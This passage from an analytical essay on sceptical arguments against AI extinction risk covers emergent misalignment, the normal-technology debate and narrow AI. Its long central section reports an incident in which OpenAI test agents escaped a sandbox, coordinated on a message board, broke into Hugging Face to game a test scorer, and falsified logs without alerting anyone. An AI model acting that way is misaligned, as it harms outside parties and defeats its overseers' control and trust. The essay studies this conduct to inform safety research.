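where $\nabla_\theta f(q)$ measures how sensitive that answer is to each weight. The change is zero only if the lesson leaves alone the combination of weights that matters for $q$. A spam filter avoids the problem because it answers no other questions. In a general-purpose model, the same weights help to produce every answer.

This explains why a lesson may spread, but not why the behaviour that spreads is malicious. One explanation is that the model has learned from its training text to imitate many kinds of people, and that the easiest way to produce harmful code is to become more like a malicious or careless character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025), from OpenAI, provides some support for this. The researchers identified a pattern inside the model that corresponds to such a character and showed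 that it influences the bad answers. They also found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely restore good behaviour.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why the effect is stronger on some questions than on others. They compared the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, before and after fine-tuning. The activations changed in fairly similar ways on the training prompts and on the unrelated test questions. The activations from before fine-tuning could also help predict how badly the model would later answer a particular question.

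The same researchers varied the training to try to teach the model its narrow task without the wider damage. None of their strong runs produced a model that learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They tried this with only one narrow task, and someone may still find a method that works.

In these experiments, the models wrote alarming answers to questions, but writing about enslaving humanity is far from being able to do it. The researchers also chose training data that no sensible company would use on purpose, and the results from the models trained on secure code suggest that ordinary fine-tuning is usually harmless in this respect. Still, an engineer cannot assume that a model will behave narrowly just because its most recent training was narrow, so someone has to test it on questions outside the task.

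### Where the premise still holds

Plenty of AI in use is as narrow as the sceptics say. Banks use small models to flag suspicious payments, car parks to read number plates, and email services to sort messages. These programs are fast and cheap to run, and engineers can test them thoroughly because they have only a few possible outputs. There is little reason to replace them with a general model. Firms have also been slow to reorganise their work around general systems.

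The risk depends mainly on the most capable AI systems and on what people allow them to do, so counting AI programs is the wrong way to assess the objection, even though most of them may well be narrow.

The most prominent technical sceptics point instead to the limits of language models. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his part in developing neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that text leaves out most of what people and animals learn by seeing and acting, and that AI needs internal models of how the physical world works. Gary Marcus, another critic of extinction talk, thinks language models generalise poorly beyond their training data and make mistakes no competent person would. In September 2026 he disputed a claim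 that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

They may both be right about human-level intelligence, and METR's results on judgement are the kind of evidence they would expect. The 2022 researchers who said never can also defend their answer, because Gates asked about a system that can do every human job, and nobody has built one. But the simpler claim that each AI system does one bounded job has failed, because a system can do hundreds of unrelated things while still falling well short of a human being.

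Neither LeCun nor Marcus gives much support to the second half of the premise, that AI will stay narrow. LeCun is trying to build the more general systems he thinks language models cannot become. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with older methods based on explicit rules, because he thinks the combination would generalise better. If either succeeds, AI will become less narrow by a different route.

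## AI agents given a bounded test break into Hugging Face, July 2026

Engineers who accept that AI models have become general could still hope to keep them safe by giving them narrow jobs. In July 2026 OpenAI gave its agents a very narrow job, a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent receives a piece of software with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to find out how dangerous a model could be and what safeguards it needs. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer with no open connection to the internet.

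Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, and OpenAI did not discover its part in the attack until 20 July.

### From a note to an attack

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to May. During training, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note for other agents on a shared internal service. Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. By 4 July the agents were using the service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board a day later.

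OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises reconstructing what followed. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards.

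OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were a small minority. But when the attack began, 533 agents were already established on the board, and more than 90% of them took part. So the low overall share seems to be due more to a lack of opportunity than to restraint.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied private program code and test data, and obtained credentials for other company systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets. The company had informed law enforcement but did not know whose agents were responsible. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the records were full of attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish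 a defender from an attacker. The staff then used a model on their own computers.

On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own network, where agents had already gained control of a group of research computers. OpenAI stopped the test and connected the two break-ins the next day.

### A scanner with the same assignment

A conventional vulnerability scanner is a program that security staff use to look for weak points in their systems. It sends prepared queries to a list of machines, compares the replies with a database of known flaws and produces a report. Related tools can also run ready-made attacks. The table compares a scanner's options with what the agents did.

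| Action | Scanner | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Check the target for known flaws | Yes | Yes |
| Write and run a new program | No | Yes |
| Look for answers on other companies' computers | No | Yes |
| Ask other agents for help | No | Yes |
| Falsify the record of its own actions | No | Yes, in small trials |
| Decline to take part in an attack | No | Yes, but rarely |

The scanner lacks most of these options because its programmers never wrote them. Given an impossible task, it would run its checks, report that it found nothing and stop. OpenAI's technical report describes a test environment in which agents could have a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software. They could therefore attempt anything they could express in code.

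A narrow task limits what counts as success, but the actions a system can take to get there depend on how narrow the system itself is. ExploitGym gave a narrow task to a broad system, so only the sandbox limited what the system could do.

Narrow software can get out of hand too. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) compares the incident to the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released in 1988. It spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers. But the worm could spread only in the ways its author had programmed, whereas nobody at OpenAI had written an attack on Hugging Face. Schneier also asks why OpenAI isn't facing charges under America's computer-crime law. Part of the reason may be that the law mainly covers people who break in intentionally, and no person chose this target.

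### What the agents were looking for

The models write out their reasoning before they act, so the investigators could look for motives in it. Many of the agents had a task that was impossible to solve in the intended way. They soon worked out the flag by other means, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They then looked for a way to fool the scorer, hoping that data on Hugging Face would show how it worked.

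Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack at its peak. It classified 97 as mentioning access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as mentioning solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The difference matters for designing better tests, but on either account the agents attacked a company to pass a test.

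They gained nothing by it, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained the flag. An agent that had worked out the flag could have submitted it and passed.

The figures on motives are rough. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was assessing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not have time to check in detail how the motives were classified.

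### An ordinary goal and unauthorised steps

According to the loss-of-control argument, a capable system with almost any goal has reasons to acquire access and resources and to avoid correction. The incident resembles that prediction. The agents had an ordinary goal, passing a test, and pursued it by acquiring internet access, credentials and the use of other people's computers. Of the 100 agents, 66 expressed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what the agent had done, although the falsifications were small trials, apparently meant to fool the scorer rather than people.

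The agents understood their assignment. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. One agent refused to join. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, calling it manipulation. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried.

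Other behaviour fits the argument less well. Omohundro's chess machine resists being switched off, but some of these agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs or ruin their scores, so that others could learn about the scorer. Many of the volunteers believed they had already failed and so had little to lose, but that doesn't explain why they helped. OpenAI thinks training agents to work in teams taught them to cooperate where they shouldn't, and it found that they adopted goals from one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A machine that single-mindedly pursued its own goal would have ignored the message unless obeying it served that goal.

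Training may also explain the hacking itself. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat and to probe the surrounding computers became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded some of these attempts. The agents may have learned hacking as a habit, without working out that access is useful for almost any purpose. This explanation is more ordinary than instrumental convergence but hardly more reassuring, because developers reward models for succeeding at tasks and can't always see how the models succeeded.

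### A badly guarded test

A sceptic can tell the same story as a failure of security and test design. OpenAI set agents to hacking tasks, switched off the filters that would normally block such work, and gave some of the agents far more time to reason than its customers' agents get. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. A task that no model had solved was therefore

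$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47$$

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. If OpenAI had removed the impossible tasks, or let agents give up without penalty, most of them might never have gone looking for another way.

People also had chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced another alert to an ExploitGym run, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

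SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating whatever runs code and monitoring the credentials that programs use, both of which were good advice before AI agents existed. It treats only the attacker's speed and autonomy as new. This slightly understates what the agents did, because OpenAI says they also found and used several previously unknown flaws.

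The damage was also limited. According to an account on Schneier's blog, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Most of this seems right, and OpenAI accepts much of it. But while poor security explains how the agents got out, it doesn't explain why they attacked another company once they could. A scanner in the same insecure sandbox would have kept checking its list. Even on the sceptic's account, the agents needed strong barriers, because giving them a narrow task did not keep their behaviour narrow.

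OpenAI's best evidence for the sceptic comes from experiments after the incident. It found that the instructions and software around its commercial products could cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. These are the company's own preliminary results, but they suggest that the July agents were much worse behaved than the ones customers use. Even a low rate can matter when there are many agents, though. If each of $N$ agents independently has a probability $p$ of starting an attack, the chance that at least one does so is

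$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With 20,000 agents and a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, the chance of it happening at least once is about 86%. Those numbers are illustrative, but in July one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others.

### From a break-in to extinction

The incident is poor evidence about whether AI could end humanity. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the published findings suggests that they meant to harm anyone. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. An agent that will break into a company's servers to get a better score might still refuse to help kill people.

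People also regained control. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, and by 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model. The incident therefore falls well short of the stricter definition of loss of control. It comes closer to the European Union's looser one, because for more than a week OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing.

The limited damage is not strong evidence of safety either. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, suddenly stopped, and the investigators could not find out why. The agents also worked together clumsily. They overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to pause and spent days on elaborate schemes to defeat a check that didn't exist. More capable agents might not waste effort this way.

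OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". That seems fair as a warning about agents that enter computers without authorization. Treating it as a warning about extinction requires further argument.

### Another model on OpenAI's own network

Another internal model also strayed from its assignment, besides the two that attacked Hugging Face. On 19 July, in a separate test run, agents using this model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. OpenAI says the model belonged to the same family as its next model, Astra, but differed in the later stages of training, which shape much of a model's behaviour.

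The unusually persistent prototype was therefore not the only agent that was hard to keep to a narrow job. A sceptic can fairly reply that OpenAI didn't intend to release this other model, and that it ran in the same badly guarded environment. OpenAI has since begun to isolate its test computers more strictly and to spend more on automated monitoring of its agents' reasoning, which are safeguards a chess program doesn't need. It gives Astra's capabilities as a further reason for these stricter safeguards.

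## Two arguments of 2025: AGI is a myth, and AI is a normal technology

A sceptic can accept that many AI systems are general, and that some broke into another company's servers, and still think that talk of extinction is a mistake. Two works from 2025 take this position. Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech, who has studied information technology policy for four decades, argues that artificial general intelligence is a myth. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI is a powerful but familiar kind of technology that will change society over decades and that people can keep under control. Both arguments could succeed even if step 1 of the objection is false.

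### Mueller's case against AGI

Mueller's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the Journal of Cyber Policy, calls AGI an illusion in its subtitle. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024) summarises an earlier version that came out the same year. Mueller argues, first, that nobody can say what general intelligence in a machine would be. Second, he argues that a machine doesn't become autonomous just by becoming more capable, and that people who expect it to are treating it as if it were human. Third, he argues that belief in the myth makes governments more likely to impose sweeping controls, although the right policy, in Georgia Tech's summary of his view, depends on the specific AI application.

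He is right that the term causes confusion. In early 2026 a commentary in Nature argued that AGI had already arrived, because large language models have enough breadth and depth to meet the standard we apply to people. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, replied that this is true only "if we squint". Others who know these models well expect AGI in the 2030s, or never.

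Still, the vagueness of "AGI" weakens only the arguments that rely on the term. Someone who fears loss of control can instead list the abilities a system would need: finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software, carrying out a long plan without help, getting other agents to join in, hiding what it is doing, and doing these things better than the people trying to stop it. Researchers can test each ability separately without deciding whether together they amount to general intelligence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed clumsy versions of most of these abilities, but they did not outmatch the defenders for long, and the argument for extinction depends most on the ability to outmatch defenders.

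Mueller's complaint does more damage to forecasts. Anyone who predicts AGI by 2030 without defining it has made no prediction that we can check.

His claim about autonomy is also correct as far as it goes. The best chess programs are far stronger than any human player, and they do nothing until somebody gives them a position. But developers add autonomy on purpose, because customers will pay for software that finishes a job without supervision. In July 2026, agents pursuing a goal set by OpenAI's staff chose to attack another company, Hugging Face. Mueller could reply that a machine working towards somebody else's goal isn't truly autonomous, and he may be right, but Hugging Face still had to lock the agents out.

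The worry about sweeping controls is a reason to legislate carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real. Mueller's preference for rules about particular applications makes sense for a medical device or a hiring tool. But such rules would have missed most of the July agents, which ran on an internal research model and so had no application for a specialised regulator to supervise. Any rule that would have caught them early has to apply to the developer.

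### Why a powerful technology can spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" to mean that it is a tool, that its effects will arrive as gradually as those of earlier general-purpose technologies, and that we should govern it without drastic measures. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word does not mean unimportant.

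They divide progress into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or a firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of that use, which may require firms, habits and laws to change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides hosted by the World Bank, Narayanan uses programming as an example: first a language model, then a code editor built on it, then individuals making simple apps. A laboratory breakthrough can speed up invention without speeding up the other stages.

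"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics, because the large gains came only when owners redesigned their factories around production lines. For AI, the paper cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

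Where mistakes are dangerous, caution slows adoption further. The health-software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting the disease from its treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

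They think unreliability is a major obstacle for AI agents too. Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a newer paper, with both men among its co-authors, which proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. Suppose an agent books nine trips in ten correctly. If it fails only on night trains, its owner can book those by hand. If it fails at random, the chance that it gets ten bookings in a row right is

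$$0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$$

and the owner has to check them all. The two agents have the same accuracy, but only one of them saves much work.

The diffusion argument is persuasive about jobs and economic growth but weaker against existential risk, because a catastrophe doesn't require most firms to use AI. The attack on Hugging Face required only one company to run a test. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a follow-up by Kapoor and Narayanan, largely accepts this for misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case against catastrophe therefore depends on a separate argument, about power.

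### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they say people can stop a capable system from acquiring much of it. Those who fear superintelligence usually doubt this, so they concentrate on giving the system the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power, by having developers give each system only the access its task needs, make its actions reversible where possible, and install automatic cut-offs. They also expect more and more human work to consist of specifying tasks for AI and supervising the results.

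The July incident tested this idea directly, with mixed results. OpenAI's agents exploited software flaws to get internet access and other companies' credentials, so their capability gave them power that nobody had granted. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that OpenAI had neglected the safeguards they recommend. But those safeguards also rely on software, and a system that keeps getting better at hacking will keep testing them.

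Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument about the imaginary machine that turns the world into paperclips. If a robot told to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" stole them or broke traffic laws, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with more. OpenAI did stop using the research model after the July attack, but the damage had already happened during the test. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's risks to come primarily from deployment rather than development, but this harm came from a model still in development.

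The argument also assumes that early tests reveal how a system will behave later. "AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that leading models have already shown some deception, and treats detecting it as an engineering problem in which developers have the advantage, because they can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help. That may be true, but the experiments with a trigger phrase hidden in the training data show that a model can pass ordinary tests and behave badly afterwards.

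### A speculative risk

In catastrophic misalignment, an advanced AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions, with disastrous results. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a *speculative* risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero and that more research could tell us. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is different in their view, because no observation made now can reveal whether one will happen.

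The distinction is useful for deciding what to study. It matters less for deciding how much to worry. If $q$ is the chance that the danger is real and $r$ the chance of catastrophe if it is, then the overall chance is

$$P=q\,r$$

If there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance of catastrophe is 0.5%. We would have the same reason to take precautions against a danger that we knew to be real and that had a 0.5% chance of happening. The comparison with the asteroid is also doubtful. Its path didn't depend on anyone's decisions, but the danger from AI depends on what developers build and how careful they are, so it is partly like nuclear war.

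Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They therefore want policies that most people can accept and that help, or at least do no harm, whichever side is right. Examples include research on risks, protection for whistleblowers and early-warning systems.

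"AI as Normal Technology" concedes more than its title suggests. It leaves military AI out of its analysis. It says the risk of bioweapons is real, but attributes it more to existing weaknesses in society's defences than to AI. It accepts that a very large company could cause a disaster before market forces punished it, for instance if one agent controlled almost every consumer device and destroyed people's data. It also acknowledges that if its view of AI is wrong, some of the policies it favours, such as encouraging open models, might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

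### Resilience and restriction

They broadly favour *resilience*, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and oppose *nonproliferation*, which means limiting how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI. In 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson called the original essay "one of the best and wisest pieces of writing" about AI. He found support for it in the labour market, where even radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate, were seeing rising employment and wages. But on policy, he thought that AI's unpredictable new dangers, especially in hacking and biology, could justify extraordinary government action.

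Kapoor and Narayanan answered in May 2026. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, restricts people who aren't themselves causing the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Nuclear nonproliferation could work partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and they say freely downloadable models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to control what researchers and companies may publish.

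They point out that the American government once treated encryption software as a weapon and criminally investigated a programmer who released some. Online banking now depends on encryption. They also note that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and that defenders learned to use them. Hugging Face's experience supports them here, since the safety filters on commercial models hindered its defenders.

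A delay of a few months may be worth more than "AI as Normal Technology" suggests if defenders use the time to repair their systems, and the paper allows that some testing before release could help in this way. It expects a rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at particular risk. Its case is weakest where resilience depends on many government agencies legislating, spending money and cooperating, which the paper itself says the American government is bad at. A fair comparison of restrictions and resilience would consider how governments would actually carry out each. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is worth doing under either policy.

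### Where the two camps agree

Much of the opposition comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates sharply once AI automates AI research. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that we can control AI well enough without aligning it. It also objects to labelling a risk "speculative" and then giving it low priority. In *AI is not normal technology*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. This argument is no better than dismissing a risk because it resembles a film.

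The two camps then jointly wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025 and which lists eleven points of agreement. Its key term is "strong AGI", defined as systems that learn, adapt, act alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything humans do, but faster and more cheaply. This demanding definition is clear enough to answer much of Mueller's complaint. Everyone who signed agrees that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI exists, and that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, it will not be normal at all.

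So the dispute is largely about whether strong AGI will come, and how soon. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it solely in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long use in the real world. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

They agree on more about safety than either camp's reputation would suggest. They say that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no current system should have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They also want governments to watch for secret, rapid improvement in AI inside a company, which they call potentially catastrophic. Two of the best-known critics of AI hype signed this statement, which someone who considers existential risk science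 fiction could not easily do.

Members of both camps spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. This makes recent news hard to use as evidence in the dispute. Both sides expected AI systems to master most existing tests within a few years, so GPT-6 Astra's high scores don't support one side over the other. Both also thought that AI might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably in 2029. One shared expectation is already in doubt. They wrote that AI wouldn't be able to operate autonomously for long periods before strong AGI, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept their own message board going for days without anyone's permission.

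### Slow adoption and fast research

The Census Bureau's survey of American businesses is one of the better measures of AI adoption. By July 2026, 22% of firms were using AI, up from 18% eight months earlier on the same question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that rate, half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would be using AI in early 2031. Adoption could speed up. The figure also doesn't measure how much work AI does at each firm, so it may overstate how far AI has changed business. This gradual adoption fits Narayanan and Kapoor's picture well and is evidence against the expectation that AI would have transformed the whole economy by now.

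AI companies describe much faster change in their own work. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. In September it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, and it benefits from appearing to be ahead. The share of code Claude writes is a poor measure of progress, because writing code is only part of research. OpenAI's success rates for its own coding agents are less impressive.

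Both sets of figures can be accurate, because an AI company that uses AI for research avoids many of the delays in Narayanan and Kapoor's account. It doesn't have to persuade a cautious hospital or redesign a factory, and its staff can often check the results by running the code. This is why *AI 2027* puts so much emphasis on research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 458* (2026) that we may soon be able to build a system "smart enough to develop its own successor". He thinks this would start a process of *recursive self-improvement*, in which each generation of AI builds a better one.

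A formula that engineers use for parallel computing shows what a figure like 26% could mean. If AI takes over a share $a$ of the work and does it $k$ times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-a)+a/k}$$

With $a=0.26$, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast, even if AI did its share instantly. With $a=0.9$ the limit is 10 times, and with $a=0.99$ it is 100. Partial automation therefore helps only moderately, as both camps said in their joint statement, and the effects are dramatic only when very little human work remains. The calculation overstates the possible speedup, because work that Claude leads still takes some human time.

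The two camps disagree about what the last few per cent of the work will be. Better AI could do it if it is more thinking and programming, but a cleverer model will not remove the delay if it is waiting for experiments, new chips or experience with real users. The rapid rise in Anthropic's figure is some evidence for the view that progress will be faster, but we can't tell from it which kind of work is left.

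Narayanan and Kapoor have written that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said that the normal-technology framework is correct and useful unless or until there is a discontinuity, and that he isn't losing sleep over recursive self-improvement. One reason, given in the original essay, is that AI developers already rely heavily on AI, so automation will probably increase gradually, without a single decisive moment.

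The exception is sensible, but it makes the view harder to use against talk of existential risk. Several companies are openly trying to automate AI research, and *AI 2027* predicts that things will go wrong mainly through such automation. The framework does not apply if the companies succeed, so it offers no reassurance about that case.

### The checkpoints to extinction

Writing in Noema, Blake Richards and his co-authors offered another way to judge how close the danger is. They observed that species have wiped out others by competing with them for resources, hunting them, or changing the environment. Intelligence was not decisive, since the spread of plants probably helped to cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian period, and many of the species that died out were presumably more intelligent than plants. AI cannot yet threaten us in any of these ways on its own, and they think it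 would have to pass several checkpoints that people would notice before it could.

Nobody is close to the first, a fully automated economy, because people still do much of the physical work in mines, power stations and chip factories. Another checkpoint is autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction. No government is publicly known to have authorized AI to launch nuclear weapons, though the false alarm of 1983 shows that a system can be dangerous without passing this checkpoint.

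Richards and his colleagues also treat the growth of AI's infrastructure as a checkpoint, since "data centers do not build themselves". People still decide whether to build each one, but AI companies have mostly chosen to build more.

The answer is least clear for the last possibility they consider, that AI manipulates people into doing what it cannot do itself. They wrote in 2023 that some systems could already pass for human during a phone call. By July 2026 OpenAI's agents had at least considered manipulating a researcher, though no AI system is known to have persuaded anyone to build it a power station.

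On this evidence, AI has not yet passed the most important checkpoints, which is good reason to doubt that current AI could kill everyone by itself. But the list omits two developments that now seem relevant: AI doing a large share of AI research, and agents breaking into outside computers. It also applies only to AI acting alone. Someone who used a biological design tool to start a pandemic would not have to pass any of these checkpoints.

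The Noema article also argues that a superintelligent system would want to preserve humanity, because it would depend on us as we depend on plants for oxygen. This assumes the system plans for its own long-term survival. We can't take that for granted, since some of the July agents were willing to risk ending their own runs. A system that did plan for its survival would also have a reason to become less dependent on us.

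Checkpoints are useful only if the people watching them are willing to stop. OpenAI had several warnings before the July attack and let the testing continue.

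## Proposals to build only narrow systems

Sceptics say that AI is narrow, but several people who take the risk of extinction seriously propose keeping it narrow as a safety policy. Their proposals include designs and rules, unlike Pinker's one-sentence advice not to build an all-powerful computer. For any of them to work, narrow systems would have to supply most of what people want from AI and stay narrow once people started using them.

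### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, is the best evidence that narrow systems can be very useful. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and its shape largely determines what it does in the body. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the position of each atom from the amino acid sequence and gives a confidence score for the prediction.

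In the contest CASP, teams predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its main score is

$$\text{GDT}=\frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}$$

where $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within $d$ ångströms of their measured position. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of an atom. In 2020 the second version of AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regarded anything above about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, against nearly 3 for the next best team.

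DeepMind and a European research institute have since published the predicted shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Biologists have used them to work on malaria vaccines and to piece together the huge structure that controls what enters a cell's nucleus. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The predictions are less useful for proteins with regions that have no fixed shape, but those regions usually get a low confidence score.

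None of this raises a concern about loss of control. AlphaFold was trained to match known protein shapes. It returns coordinates and stops, and a scientist decides what to do with them. People might still misuse such tools, as the list of poisons showed.

AlphaFold had advantages that many jobs lack. Its question has a definite answer, and it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. Nobody has a comparable collection for running a hospital or negotiating a contract. So AlphaFold is strong evidence that a narrow system can achieve a lot, but weaker evidence that narrow systems could replace general ones.

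### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a more general kind of tool. He did so in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a review of a small group that expected future AI to pursue a goal with superhuman ability and therefore wanted to design a safe goal. He estimated a greater than 90% chance that even a carefully designed goal would end in disaster. He argued that complex plans usually fail without practice, and that this one would risk the whole world on an untested theory.

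His alternative was modelled on Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. In symbols, both a tool and an agent work out

$$A^{*}=\arg\max_{A}P(A,D)$$

meaning the action $A$ that scores highest on some measure $P$, given the data $D$. The tool then displays $A^{*}$, with its reasons and the alternatives, while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, and that a tool has no reason to deceive anyone because nothing in it is trying to bring about an outcome.

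People had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore a theory of safe goals, so the remedy was to stop people from launching such systems. This is a good reply about reckless people, but it overlooks that developers may also build agents for the more ordinary reason that customers prefer them.

The separation between tool and agent is also easy to remove, because a few lines of software that execute $A^{*}$ turn the tool into an agent. Having a person approve each plan gives some protection, but the summary may leave out a serious drawback, and people check less carefully as they come to trust a system. *Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the best plan may be to let the tool act, since it is one of the most useful resources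 available. The tool could recommend this without wanting anything.

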